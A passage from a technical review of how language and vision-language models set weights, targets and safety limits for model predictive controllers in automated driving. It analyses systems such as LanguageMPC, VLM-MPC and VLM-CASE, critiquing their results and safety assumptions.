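Over all 125 scenes, LanguageMPC had 3 collisions and the fixed-weight MPC had 13. The fixed-weight MPC also failed to reach its destination within 200 seconds in 15 scenes, compared with 3 for LanguageMPC. The paper's text reports no collisions for LanguageMPC, but its results table lists three in emergency avoidance. Sha and colleagues emphasize a composite score, but the collision counts are easier to interpret.

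At junctions, at least part of the gain probably came from driving more cautiously. LanguageMPC took an average of 42.2 seconds to cross junctions without signals, compared with 30.7 for the fixed-weight MPC, and 25.7 seconds compared with 17.7 at junctions with signals. More cautious fixed weights might also have avoided those four collisions, but nobody tested them. The emergency scenes are better evidence because LanguageMPC was slightly faster there (16.7 seconds compared with 17.3) and still had fewer collisions (3 compared with 8), though 25 scenes is a small sample.

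In an ablation, the researchers switched off parts of the system at roundabouts and junctions without signals. When GPT-3.5 supplied only the predicted paths and the mask, there were two collisions at roundabouts and one at junctions, the same as with the fixed-weight MPC. When it supplied only the action bias and the weights, there were no collisions, but the crossing time at junctions rose to 44.0 seconds. Adding the paths and the mask to that version prevented one more failure to arrive. The mask, which can hide a vehicle from the controller, therefore had no measured effect on collisions in these scenes. The ablation did not test the bias and the weights separately, so it is unclear whether tuning the weights helped or whether the action bias prevented the collisions by slowing the car.

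### Scores from one to ten

In June 2026, Martinez-Baselga and colleagues at Delft University of Technology published a design in which the language model does not set part of the safety cost. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, sets the target speed and six cost weights for the controller, an MPPI planner. The weights cover speed, acceleration, steering rate, steering angle, position in the lane and collision risk.

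To calculate the risk, a program estimates the probability P_a of hitting each nearby vehicle at each step of a candidate plan, and combines these into

P = 1 − Π (1 − P_a)

Two vehicles with probabilities of 2% and 3% give a combined probability P of 4.9%. This treats the vehicles as independent, which is doubtful when both are reacting to the same obstacle. The risk cost is P times a soft weight, which the language model can change, plus the fixed heavy penalty when P is above 5%.

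GPT-4o-mini does not write the weights themselves. It gives each of the six terms an integer score, and the program calculates

weight = nominal weight × score ÷ mean of the six scores

where the nominal weights are values that the researchers tuned by hand. The paper describes the scale as 1 to 10, but the printed instructions to the model allow 0 to 10. The difference matters, since a zero would switch a cost off altogether, and the soft risk cost is one of the six.

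The published scores for two requests show what the rescaling does. The scores are in brackets.

| Weight | Nominal | "I'm feeling dizzy" | "We are very late, please be quick" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.2 | 1.89 (5) | 4.57 (9) |
| Acceleration | 0.5 | 0.60 (7) | 0.23 (2) |
| Steering rate | 0.1 | 0.12 (7) | 0.07 (3) |
| Steering angle | 2.0 | 2.06 (6) | 1.38 (3) |
| Lane position | 300 | 257 (5) | 277 (4) |
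| Soft collision risk | 100 | 86 (5) | 115 (5) |

If all six scores were equal, every weight would stay at its nominal value. For the dizzy passenger, the risk score is 5, but comfort scores of 7, 7 and 6 raise the mean to 5.83, so the risk weight falls from 100 to about 86. For the passenger in a hurry, the risk score is also 5, but the mean falls to 4.33, so the risk weight rises to 115 and the car appears to become more careful when the passenger is in a hurry.

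A weight matters only relative to the others, so that reading is wrong. The nominal risk weight is 45 times the speed weight. The ratio stays at 45 for the dizzy passenger but drops to 25 for the one in a hurry, whose car will therefore take more risk to gain speed. The nominal risk weight is also 200 times the acceleration weight. That ratio drops to 143 for the dizzy passenger, whose car therefore brakes less readily to avoid a small risk. Dividing by the mean leaves all these ratios unchanged but keeps the overall size of the cost steady. This matters in MPPI because the averaging depends on absolute differences in cost between plans, and because the heavy penalty is a fixed number.

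### What the passenger confirms, and what the car does

Before the new weights take effect, the passenger sees a summary in non-technical language and can accept it or ask for changes. For "I'm feeling dizzy", the summary listed gentler turns and no sudden acceleration or braking, but did not mention any change in how the car handles risk. The printed instructions to the model do not explain the rescaling, so GPT-4o-mini lacked the information to report such a change. Confirmation helps passengers correct a misinterpreted request, but they cannot reject a side effect that the summary leaves out. Software could generate a more reliable summary from the final weights.

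Martinez-Baselga and colleagues tried eight requests in a merging scene from nuPlan, a collection of recorded driving scenes for testing planners. The scores changed in sensible directions, but the driving changed much less. The target speed was 10 m/s for a passenger who felt dizzy and 20 m/s for one who asked the car to be quick, but the average speeds were 3.33 and 3.52 m/s because the surrounding traffic limited the car's speed.

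The comfort results do not support the paper's statement that comfort requests lowered acceleration and steering rates. With the dizzy passenger's settings, the average acceleration was 0.25 m/s². When the passenger reported feeling better and asked for normal driving, it fell to 0.22 m/s², and the steering moved more slowly too. "Be conservative" produced 0.28 m/s², the same as "We are very late, please be quick". These differences may be noise, because the paper gives one figure per request with no measure of spread, and MPPI samples its plans at random.

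The fixed penalty also has limits because it is still a cost. In a ramp-merging test, the car collided while using weights written for a clear road.

### Keeping collision avoidance as a hard constraint

An earlier system for mobile robots, by a team that overlaps with the one at TU Delft, avoided this weakness. Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Hey Robot!*, used the same scores and division by the mean, and even let GPT-4o-mini write new cost terms. But the language model could not edit the hard constraint that the robot must not overlap any person's predicted position. A simulated robot drove along a corridor with pedestrians ten times under each of six instructions, and none of the 60 runs ended in a collision. One instruction falsely described the place as a factory without humans, but the constraint still applied, so the description affected only the robot's style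 of driving.

The soft costs were less dependable. "Drive carefully" cut the average speed from 2.49 to 1.38 m/s, but the robot also came closer to people, with its closest approach falling from 0.22 to 0.15 m. When the instruction was to stay at least 1.5 m from pedestrians, the closest approach averaged 1.16 m. In a separate test of the scoring step, "Be smoother" failed in 2 of 10 trials. In those trials, GPT-4o-mini raised the scores for smoothness but raised the scores for staying on the path even more, so the smoothness weights did not increase after rescaling.

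### Speed and headway for car following

A car that only has to stay in its lane and keep a sensible distance from the car ahead needs fewer settings. In *VLM-MPC* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2024), a VLM uses the front camera image to set a desired speed, a desired headway, a weight on the headway, an effort weight and the horizon. *VLM-MPC* fixes the speed weight at 1, so the VLM sets the other two weights relative to it. The headway is a time gap, and the desired distance is the headway times the speed, plus a standstill gap. At 6.4 m/s, a headway of 2.6 seconds means nearly 17 m plus that gap. Keeping the distance is a soft cost, and the only limits, on speed and acceleration, are also soft.

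CLIP, a model that matches images to short descriptions, gives the VLM labels for the weather, light and road. The first request in each scene also contains typical parameter values, which Long and colleagues fitted to recorded drives and averaged for each combination of rain, darkness and junctions. Some of these averages are odd. Away from junctions, the stored speed is 5.1 m/s for rain by day but 6.4 m/s for rain at night, the same as for a dry day.

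They tested the design on 303 scenes from nuScenes, a set of recordings from Boston and Singapore. The fixed MPC used the stored averages for each type of scene, so the comparison measures what a VLM adds to a lookup table. They measured safety by post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and another arriving there. The paper gives the lowest value for each of eight groups of scenes.

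With the VLM, that lowest value was higher in six of the eight groups. Across all groups, however, the lowest value was 1.03 seconds with the VLM and 1.10 seconds with the fixed MPC. Both stayed above the 1-second threshold that Long and colleagues treat as critical. When a language model planned the motion directly, the value fell to 0.45 seconds, and one plan required braking at 23 m/s², more than twice the acceleration of gravity. As in the lane-choice experiments, most of the safety seems to have come from the controller. The clearest benefit of the VLM was a smoother ride. Root-mean-square acceleration was lower than with the fixed MPC in all eight groups, by 11% on average.

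Removing the labels for weather and road cut the share of scenes completed from 99.7% to 87.5%, because LLaVA 1.6, the small VLM in the main test, sometimes returned no parameters or put them in the wrong format. Newer or larger models should have less trouble with this, and GPT-4o completed every scene. Removing the stored averages hardly affected completion and raised the lowest post-encroachment time in five of the eight groups, but it more than doubled the root-mean-square acceleration on rainy nights.

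### Eleven settings on a small car

The MPCxLLM module in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* runs on a 1:10 scale car and gives the language model more control. The language model can set eleven numbers: five cost weights, five limits on speed and acceleration, and the safety margin at the edge of the track.

The permitted ranges are wide. The track margin can go from 0 to 1.0, with a default of 0.45, so a valid reply can remove the margin entirely. The acceleration limit can rise to 20 m/s², four times its default. The printed list gives the speed weight a range of 0 to 2 but a default of 10. This is probably a misprint, but a parser that enforced the list would reject the controller's default.

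The model that chooses these numbers has to fit on the car's computer. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and paired it with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a store of notes and adds the most relevant ones to the request. The notes include a rule that the maximum speed must be higher than the minimum and an explanation that a low limit on lateral acceleration gives a gentler ride. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen on 150 example replies from GPT-4o, then compressed it by storing its parameters with less precision.

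In simulation, the model received four instructions: keep away from the walls, hold 1.25 m/s, drive in reverse at 1 m/s, and reduce jerkiness. The table gives the average reduction in error compared with the default MPC.

| Language model | Without notes | With notes | With notes and fine-tuning | Fine-tuned and compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.2% | 46.3% | not tested | not tested |
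| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5% | 43.2% | 52.2% | 46.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | −229.6% | 39.9% | 45.1% | 44% |

The notes helped the small models most. Without them, Phi-3-mini answered the request for a less jerky ride with settings that raised the acceleration error from 1.5 to 11.8 m/s², and it did not complete the run that tested distance from the walls.

These percentages make the language models look better than they are, because the default MPC never received the instructions. It kept driving forwards along the racing line, so almost any response to a request to reverse would have scored better. Most of the gain came from the instructions to reverse and to hold a set speed. The default was a fairer baseline for jerkiness, and on that measure the compressed Qwen model that would run on the car was 3.3% worse. The scores measure how well the car followed instructions, and the experiment did not count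 collisions.

### Tuning the weights without language

None of these tests compares the language model with the obvious alternative, a learned system that tunes the same MPC from ordinary sensor data. The reinforcement-learning planners in the SUMO test replaced the MPC instead of tuning it. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (Zarrouki, Thobani and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ways to train such a tuner.

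Their tuner is a small neural network for simulated race cars. Its inputs are the car's recent speeds, turning rates and tracking errors, along with the speeds and bends coming up on the reference line. From these it sets seven weights, 50 times a second. The vehicle model and the constraints never change. To keep each weight θ within a fixed range, the program passes the network's raw output z through

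θ = ½(θ_max − θ_min) · tanh(z) + ½(θ_max + θ_min)

Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no output can take a weight outside its range.

The two established ways to train such a network are reinforcement learning and differentiable MPC. Reinforcement learning tries different weights and rewards those that make the car drive well. It learns from the car's actual behaviour, but it needs a great many trials. Differentiable MPC calculates how the planned motion would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts the network accordingly. It needs far less data, but it optimises the motion that the controller predicts, so errors in the vehicle model distort the training. Zarrouki and colleagues combined the two methods, using gradients from differentiable MPC to guide reinforcement learning.

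The table below covers 120 seconds of driving on a simulated Monza circuit. The penalty adds up tracking errors and harsh commands.

| Method | Total penalty | Training samples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights set by an expert | 993.5 | none |
| Differentiable MPC | 81.9 | 6,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 38.3 | 1.94 million |
| Combined method | 33.2 | 810,000 |

On the second training circuit, the best variants of the combined method matched plain reinforcement learning with 70.6% fewer samples. A million samples took 20 minutes on a laptop. The trained networks also worked on two circuits that were not used in training, so they had not just memorised a track.

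The gap to the expert's weights seems exaggerated because the learned tuners trained on exactly this penalty. The expert's settings were the smoothest on another measure, with a peak jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) of 16 m/s³ against 43 for the combined method. The tests also included no other traffic, so the results show how well each method tracks a line but not whether it avoids collisions.

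Even so, a tuning network that reacts to the next bend 50 times a second is better suited to routine adjustments than a language model that answers every few seconds. But the network can optimize only the reward its designers wrote, and it has no input through which a passenger could report feeling dizzy. The case for a language model is therefore strongest when the reason for a change is found only in words or in an unusual scene.

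### A price that the weights cannot outbid

A different use of differentiable MPC addresses the problem of soft safety costs. In *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control*, Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026) took a neural network already trained to drive, replaced its output layer with an MPC, and trained the network to set the MPC's targets and weights. The limits at the road edge and around other vehicles are soft, but the learned weights cannot weaken them.

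In the motorway example from the start, a squared penalty on the shortfall lets the final gap shrink below 10 m with both sets of weights. With a penalty proportional to the shortfall, the controller brakes enough to keep the full 10 m, provided the penalty per metre is larger than the increase in the rest of the objective from braking for the last bit of the gap. This increase is about 17 per metre with the effort-heavy weights and 47 with the speed-heavy ones, so a penalty of 50 per metre is enough for both.

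Doubling the two speed-heavy weights, to 2 and 20, makes no difference when the constraint is hard. When the constraint is soft, it doubles the cost of braking to about 94 per metre, which exceeds the penalty of 50 per metre for violating the constraint, and the final gap shrinks to 7.7 m. Fixing the sum of the weights prevents this. In both rows of that example the weights add up to 11, and with that sum, no split between speed and effort raises the cost of braking above 49 per metre, so the penalty is always large enough to enforce the constraint.

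Hartmann and Naghizadeh make the learned weights at each step of the plan add up to 1, and keep the penalty for a safety violation outside that sum. The network can weight some steps more heavily than others, but this scales the tracking costs and the safety penalty together. In the TU Delft design, by contrast, the risk score is one of the six numbers in the mean, so a higher score for comfort lowers the risk weight. Taking the risk weight out of the calculation would prevent this.

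Over nine training runs for each network, the constrained versions matched or beat the original networks on scenes from CARLA, nuPlan and the Waymo Open Dataset. On the Waymo scenes, which were not used in training, they left the road 16% to 26% less often. However, the controller uses the simple assumption that every other vehicle will drive straight at constant speed.

### Rules for the interface

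A language model should control few enough settings for engineers to test all the combinations. Six scores from 1 to 10 allow a million combinations, while four settings with three levels each allow 81, few enough for a simulator to run every one in a range of traffic. The pool of prepared weights in LanguageMPC is a step in this direction. Settings should stay fixed if nothing about the passenger or the scene could be a reason to change them. The horizon is one example, and an engineer should choose its length once. VLM-MPC's stored values use nine steps of roughly a tenth of a second, so the plan covers about one second, but a car braking at 3.5 m/s² from 6.5 m/s needs almost two seconds to stop.

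The permitted range for each setting should cover the values that have worked in tests, and is usually much narrower than the range the hardware allows. It should exclude zero for any weight that the controller relies on. Software should enforce the range and check the settings against each other, for example by rejecting a minimum speed above the maximum. MPCxLLM only states this speed rule in its request to the model, which the model can fail to follow.

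Weights have no natural unit, so coarse levels suit them better than decimals. But quantities such as speed and headway have meaning outside the controller, and Martinez-Baselga and colleagues found in their robot work that GPT-4o-mini chose reasonable values for such quantities directly. The software should report the weights after any rescaling, since the controller uses those.

The language model should not be able to change the collision constraints, the list of vehicles to avoid or the penalty for violating a safety limit. If a nervous passenger or a crowded street requires more caution, the designer can let the model raise the risk weight above its normal value, but never lower it below that value.

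## Letting the language model set the safety limits

A controller that responds to snow only by changing its cost weights may still let the car take a bend faster than the tyres can hold. VLM-CASE, which Yang and colleagues published in July 2026, instead uses the language model's answer to change the hard constraints. A vision-language model (VLM) labels the road and the visibility, and software turns the labels into limits on braking, steering, following distance and drift within the lane. Yang and colleagues call the permitted set of actions a context-adaptive safety envelope and describe it as formally guaranteed.

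### Four labels become two numbers

The VLM labels the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting. Its instructions describe what the conditions for each label look like and which label to use in ambiguous cases. For example, a wet road with no rain falling counts as clear weather. A lookup table converts the road surface label into a friction coefficient μ, which is the largest force the tyres can transmit divided by the weight pressing them onto the road. The values are 0.8 for a dry road, 0.4 for a wet one and 0.2 for snow.

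Each of the other three labels has a visibility score between 0 and 1, and the software averages these scores, leaving out the lighting score during the day. The 54 combinations of labels therefore produce at most 36 pairs of numbers, few enough for engineers to test every pair. A drawback of averaging is that daytime fog, however thick, can never bring the average below 0.5, because daylight has the top score of 1.

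The VLM is the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, an open model. Before fine-tuning, it got all four labels right in 42.5% of the test images from the CARLA simulator, and the road surface right in 84.5%. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 8,448 labelled images using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Accuracy rose to 98.3% for all four labels and 99.4% for the road surface.

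The training and test images came from the same simulator and seem to have been split image by image, so near-identical frames from one drive may be in both sets. Even at 99.4% accuracy, about one answer in 176 gives the wrong surface. With an answer every two seconds, that would mean an error roughly every six minutes if errors came at random.

### One budget for braking and steering

Tyres have a limited amount of grip, which braking and turning share. If a_x is the acceleration along the road and a_y the acceleration sideways, the friction circle requires

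√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μg

where g is 9.81 m/s². A car that uses 60% of its grip to turn has 80% left for braking, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. In a bend of radius R, the sideways acceleration is v²/R. On a bend with a radius of 100 m, the circle therefore allows at most 28 m/s on a dry road and 14 m/s on snow, even with no braking.

The circle is a hard constraint. The cost function also has a soft term that penalises any speed at which following the road's curve would use more than a set share of the grip. Because the plan covers the road ahead, the car slows down before it reaches a bend.

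### The safe gap grows from 13 to 98 metres

The following distance comes from responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of formulas for minimum safe distances. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They imagine that the car ahead brakes as hard as it reasonably might. The follower keeps accelerating during its response time, ρ, and only then brakes. The gap must be large enough for both cars to stop without touching. In VLM-CASE it is

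d = vρ + ½āρ² + (v + āρ)² / (2b) − v_L² / (2b_L) + Δ

where v and v_L are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the leader, ā is the ego vehicle's acceleration during the response time, b and b_L are the two braking rates, and Δ is an extra margin for poor visibility. Yang and colleagues set b to μg or the mechanical limit of the brakes, whichever is lower, so the surface label changes the required gap.

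Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s and visibility is perfect. The ego vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, and the leader can brake at 8 m/s². The ego vehicle covers 10.25 m before it brakes, and the leader needs 25 m to stop.

| Surface label | Friction | Ego braking (m/s²) | Ego braking distance (m) | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 7.85 | 28.1 | 13.4 |
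| Wet | 0.4 | 3.92 | 56.2 | 41.4 |
| Snow | 0.2 | 1.96 | 112.4 | 97.6 |

The leader's assumed braking does not depend on the label, so the 98 m gap on snow allows for a leader that still brakes as if on a dry road. If snow limited both cars to 1.96 m/s², a gap of 21 m would be enough. The larger gap is cautious but defensible. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) describes a leader braking on a cleared tyre track while the follower, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

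The visibility margin is

Δ = (d₀ + τv) · (1 − o)^α

where o is the visibility score, d₀ and τ set the size of the full margin, and α lies between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues explain that a moderate loss of visibility adds only a little distance. With an exponent below 1, the formula does the reverse. If α is 0.5, losing a quarter of the visibility already adds half the full margin. Their own results fit the formula better than the explanation. Behind a leader at constant speed, the car kept a mean gap of 24 m on a clear day and 48 m on an unlit night. A clear night with strong lighting, which scores 0.83, already gave 39 m.

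### Drift towards the lane edge

RSS normally treats sideways safety as a matter between two vehicles. Yang and colleagues apply the idea to the lane markings. If the car is heading slightly outwards, they assume that it keeps drifting for a lateral response time and then corrects with whatever grip its braking has left over. The distance it drifts is

d_lat = v_out · ρ_lat + v_out² / (2·√((μg)² − a_x²))

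and it must not exceed the space between the car and the marking.

For example, a car 4.5 m long and 1.9 m wide is travelling at 20 m/s on snow, in the centre of a lane 3.5 m wide. It points 2° off the lane's direction, which leaves 0.72 m of space on that side. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and no braking, it drifts 0.47 m. If it brakes at 1.9 m/s², it has little grip left for the correction and drifts 0.85 m, which is more than the space available, so the constraint forbids such hard braking.

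The printed formulas for this rule have inconsistent signs, so they compare a drift to the right with the space on the left. The signs in the code are presumably correct, since the simulated car kept its lane.

### The tests in CARLA

Yang and colleagues tested the design in 66 scenarios, three times each. The car drove on an urban map at 40 to 60 km/h and on a map with motorway sections at 70 to 90 km/h. It drove alone in 18 scenarios, followed a car moving at constant speed in 30, and followed a car that braked hard to a stop in 18. CARLA has no snow, so the researchers overlaid a snow texture on the road and lowered the tyre friction.

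The lead-braking scenarios were the hardest. A run failed if the car left its lane or stopped inside the minimum safe gap, so not every failure was a crash. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 18.

| Controller | Dry, clear day | Wet, heavy rain at night | Snow, clear night | All 54 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MPC | 18 | 9 | 1 | 52% |
| Reproduced VLM-MPC | 18 | 14 | 9 | 76% |
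| Fixed limits (dry road, perfect visibility) | 18 | 17 | 9 | 82% |
| Only visibility adapts | 18 | 18 | 9 | 83% |
| Only friction adapts | 18 | 17 | 18 | 98% |
| Full VLM-CASE | 18 | 18 | 18 | 100% |

The comparison with fixed limits is the most informative because the two controllers differ only in whether the limits adapt. On snow, the controller with fixed limits braked and steered harder than the surface allowed and slid out of its lane. The comparison with VLM-MPC is less direct because the original design sets speeds and weights for car following and has no steering. Yang and colleagues added a basic steering controller, and all nine of the modified version's failures on snow were lane departures.

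The ablation strongly supports the friction label, which accounts for the difference between 9 and 18 successes on snow. The visibility labels prevented only one failure, in the wet runs, but they widened the gaps. In those runs, the smallest time to collision averaged 4.56 seconds when only visibility adapted and 2.93 seconds when only friction did. The wider gap let the car brake gently and keep more grip for steering.

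On snow with no other traffic, the full VLM-CASE design completed all 18 runs. Plain MPC and the version with fixed limits each completed six, all at the lowest speed on each map. VLM-CASE averaged 44 km/h on snow, about a quarter slower than its 59 km/h average on a dry road.

Yang and colleagues did not compare their system with a controller whose limits are permanently set for snow and darkness, which would probably have passed the lead-braking test too. Compared with such a controller, adapting the limits allows higher speeds and shorter gaps in good conditions, but they did not measure this advantage. They also did not test a small image classifier in place of the VLM.

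### What the guarantee depends on

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a follower never hits the car ahead if it brakes as prescribed whenever the gap is too small. The proof assumes that the leader never brakes harder than b_L. If b_L were infinite, the follower would have to treat every moving car as a stationary obstacle, and normal traffic would be impossible. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends "reasonable and foreseeable" assumptions about other drivers for the same reason. An RSS guarantee is therefore always conditional, and VLM-CASE adds further conditions.

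One condition is that the car starts with a large enough gap. If it follows at 13 m and the label changes from dry to snow, the required gap jumps to 98 m in a single control step. No command can change the gap instantly, so the planning problem as published has no solution at that moment, and Yang and colleagues describe no fallback. Even if the car brakes as hard as snow allows while the leader continues at 20 m/s, the gap stays too small for almost four seconds. By then the car has slowed to about 12.5 m/s, and the required gap has fallen to 28 m.

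In *Safety Implications of Runtime Adaptation to Changing Operating Conditions*, Salvi, Weiß and colleagues (2022) found in simulated car following that switching RSS parameters abruptly can create critical situations, and that changing them gradually can avoid violations. Gradual change suits the following distance, which a car can only increase gradually anyway, but the friction circle has to shrink at once because grip drops as soon as the tyres reach snow.

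The guarantee also depends on the car being able to brake at μg. On a straight road it nearly always can, and if the leader brakes as hard as assumed and the ego vehicle immediately does the same, the real gap stays above the required one. In a bend, steering uses part of the grip. Braking from 21 m/s on snow, a car needs 112 m to stop on a straight road but about 127 m on a bend with a radius of 300 m. The distance formula omits those 15 m because it does not account for the friction circle, although the planning problem includes both.

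The prediction model, which ignores tyre slip, is another weak point. In *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture*, Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018) limit that kind of model to sideways accelerations below half of μg, a threshold they had found by comparing the model with a much more detailed one. On a snowy bend with a 100 m radius, this would limit the speed to 9.9 m/s, whereas the friction circle allows 14 m/s. The soft cost on cornering may keep the car within the model's valid range, depending on the share of grip it reserves, but other costs can outweigh it. In the snow runs without traffic, the VLM-CASE car came within 0.18 m of the lane edge on average, which left little room for prediction errors.

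The friction table has been shown to be accurate only in simulation. Yang and colleagues calibrated its three values in CARLA and then tested the controller there with the same values. Real roads have more than three levels of grip, and the table has no entry for ice. Black ice looks much like a wet road, for which the required gap is 41 m, but the car would need 210 m if the true friction were 0.1.

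Finally, the visibility margin protects the car only from vehicles the system has detected. When the system detects no car ahead, it assumes a very large gap and switches car following off. Poor visibility then has no effect on any limit, so the car may drive through fog as fast as on a clear day. A careful driver would slow down, because the main danger in fog is a stationary car the driver hasn't seen yet.

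### Earlier ways of adjusting RSS

When Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduced RSS in 2017, they wrote that its parameter values could differ for wet roads, ice and snow, and proposed that regulators set them. They did not say how a car would determine which values to use.

Koopman and colleagues, in a joint project with Intel, showed that the required gap depends heavily on that choice. For two cars at 25 m/s, the gaps in their table range from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on how hard each car can brake. They also found a flaw in the original formula. It compares only where the two cars stop, so it misses collisions that can happen while both are still moving if the follower has better brakes than the leader. In their example, the leader can brake at only 3 m/s² and the road is dry. The formula gives a required gap of zero, but the follower needs about 1.3 m. The 2017 proof excludes this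 case by assuming that the follower's brakes are weaker, so designers who let the label lower the leader's assumed braking as well would have to check for it.

They solved this by dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as "flat and dry" or "icy and steep", which they call micro-ODDs. An ODD, or operational design domain, is the set of conditions a system is designed for. Engineers can prove the car safe within each region by using the worst values found there, but the car may still misidentify the region it is in. VLM-CASE has much the same structure, with the VLM identifying the region. Its guarantee likewise applies to the conditions the VLM identifies, which may not be the actual ones.

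Other researchers have tried to learn the parameters from traffic. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* fits them to recordings of ordinary driving. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how other vehicles will move, infers limits on braking and acceleration from those vehicles' recent paths. However, emergency braking is rare in ordinary driving, and a vehicle's recent path gives no information about ice it has not yet reached.

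*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes an extension that lets the car swerve as well as brake, which makes the required distance much smaller. This would help less on snow, because swerving and braking share the same limited tire grip.

### Why let the label reach the limits

The best argument for this interface is that the VLM answers a factual question, such as whether the road is snowy. Anyone can check the answer against the picture, which is not possible for a choice between speed weights of 3 and 5. Engineers set the limits for each label in advance, and the VLM cannot add new ones. The limits apply whatever the rest of the cost function favours, so a passenger's wish to go faster cannot override them.

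The argument against letting the language model set the safety limits is that a wrong label can loosen a hard constraint. The ablation also shows what a persistent error would do. When only visibility adapted, the controller treated snow as a dry road throughout and failed in 9 of 18 runs.

In the worked example, the severity of the collision depends on how hard the leader can brake. A car wrongly set for a dry road follows at 13 m on snow instead of 98 m. If the leader has enough grip to brake at 8 m/s², the car hits it at about 18 m/s, having barely slowed. If snow limits the leader too, they collide at a relative speed of about 2 m/s. The same error in a bend could send the car off the road without any other vehicle involved.

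Whether the VLM makes the car safer also depends on the limits it replaces. If those limits were fixed for a dry road, a correct label of "snow" adds protection and a wrong label of "dry" leaves the friction limits unchanged. If they were fixed for snow, the VLM can only remove protection, which lets the car drive faster. A design that defaults to the dry-road limits and one that defaults to the snow limits behave identically as long as the VLM answers correctly, but differ when it gives no answer. It is safer to start from the snow limits and require evidence before relaxing them.

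### Making a wrong label less dangerous

Koopman and colleagues suggest a similar starting point, a baseline vehicle that drives very cautiously in most conditions, perhaps below 20 km/h. Engineers then add faster modes one at a time after validating each. The car would also use evidence other than the camera, so near-freezing temperatures after recent rain or snow should switch it to a mode designed for patches of ice, even if no ice is visible. A temperature reading could therefore override the label "wet" in conditions that produce black ice.

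A car that always assumed snow would leave gaps of nearly 100 m at 72 km/h, and other drivers would keep moving into them. The system therefore has to override its cautious default fairly often, when good evidence supports a shorter gap.

A VLM's confidence in its label is one such piece of evidence. *Vision-Augmented On-Track System Identification for Autonomous Racing via Attention-Based Priors* (2026) uses an image classifier that gives each type of surface a probability, then averages the surfaces' friction values, weighted by those probabilities, to get the starting value for a tyre model. Averaging suits racing but is a poor way to set a safety limit. If a road is dry with a probability of 70% and snowy with a probability of 30%, the average friction is 0.62 and the required gap is 21 m, far less than the 98 m needed if the road is snowy. A cautious controller would use the lowest friction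 among the labels with more than a small probability.

The car can also measure its grip. In Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, a language model turns a person's description of the road into an initial estimate of friction, and measurements then correct it. If the estimate is m with variance s², and a measurement M has variance r², the new estimate is

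(r²·m + s²·M) / (r² + s²)

so the more certain of the two counts for more. Wang, Deng and colleagues simulated a road with a true friction between 0.3 and 0.4 and had the person wrongly describe it as dry. The three language models they tried gave average initial estimates of 0.82 to 0.90, and the measurements brought these down to about 0.35. The car stayed within its limits in 94% to 100% of runs, depending on the language model. When the language models saw the records of the first run and received another wrong description, two lowered their initial estimates to below 0.6, but the third only went from 0.90 to 0.84.

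The initial confidence matters as much as the initial value. Suppose the first estimate is 0.9 and the measurements all read 0.35. If the standard deviation is 0.3 for the estimate and 0.05 for each measurement, one measurement lowers the estimate to 0.36. If the two standard deviations are swapped, one measurement lowers it only to 0.89, and it takes 36 measurements to move it halfway to 0.35. A language model that gives a wrong estimate with too small a standard deviation can therefore delay the correction considerably.

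Tyre measurements cover only the surface already under the car, a problem that the patent *Automated Driving Systems and Control Logic with Enhanced Longitudinal Control* also describes. The camera is therefore best used to tighten the limits before the car reaches the snow, and the tyre measurements to decide when to relax them. Even then, good measured grip on dry asphalt does not rule out ice on the next bridge.

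Limiting how far the VLM can loosen a constraint is a further safeguard. Chen and Chandra (2026), in *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, let a VLM decide how cautiously a wheeled robot approaches whatever is in front of it. Their controller uses a control barrier function, a number h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of a collision. Here h is the squared distance to an obstacle minus the square of the smallest safe distance. The controller enforces

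dh/dt ≥ −α·h

so the robot must slow down as h shrinks. If the robot is 2 m from an obstacle and the smallest safe distance is 0.8 m, it may approach at 0.84 m/s when α is 1 and at 0.42 m/s when α is 0.5.

The VLM's caution score sets α, up to a limit based on the robot's speed and surroundings. With obstacles in the same positions, the robot left 0.405 m more room for a person than for a harmless object. A wrong score makes the robot approach too fast or too slowly, but it does not change where h reaches zero. In theory, the robot still stops in time if it can brake as hard as the rule requires.

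This arrangement would only partly work for VLM-CASE. The robot's physical limits are the same whether a person or a box is in a given place, but snow lengthens a car's stopping distance. A designer can still use measured grip, temperature and the weather forecast to cap the friction value that the label can set. A "dry" label would then relax the limits only up to that cap, while a "snow" label would take effect at once.

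## When the controller cannot carry out the choice safely

A language model can choose a lane that has no usable gap, or report snow when the car ahead is 13 m away and the minimum distance in snow is 98 m. In some designs, the controller refuses the choice and asks the model again, brakes, or works gradually towards the requested manoeuvre. In others, separate software checks requests and blocks unsafe ones before they reach the controller.

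### Asking the language model again

Wang and colleagues use the optimiser to check GPT-4's choice of lane. After GPT-4 names a lane, the controller tries to solve the planning problem for that lane. If it finds a plan, GPT-4 receives a message that "the verifier is happy with" the lane. If it finds none, the message warns of a possible collision and GPT-4 chooses again. The same check runs during a lane change, so the car can abandon the change halfway.

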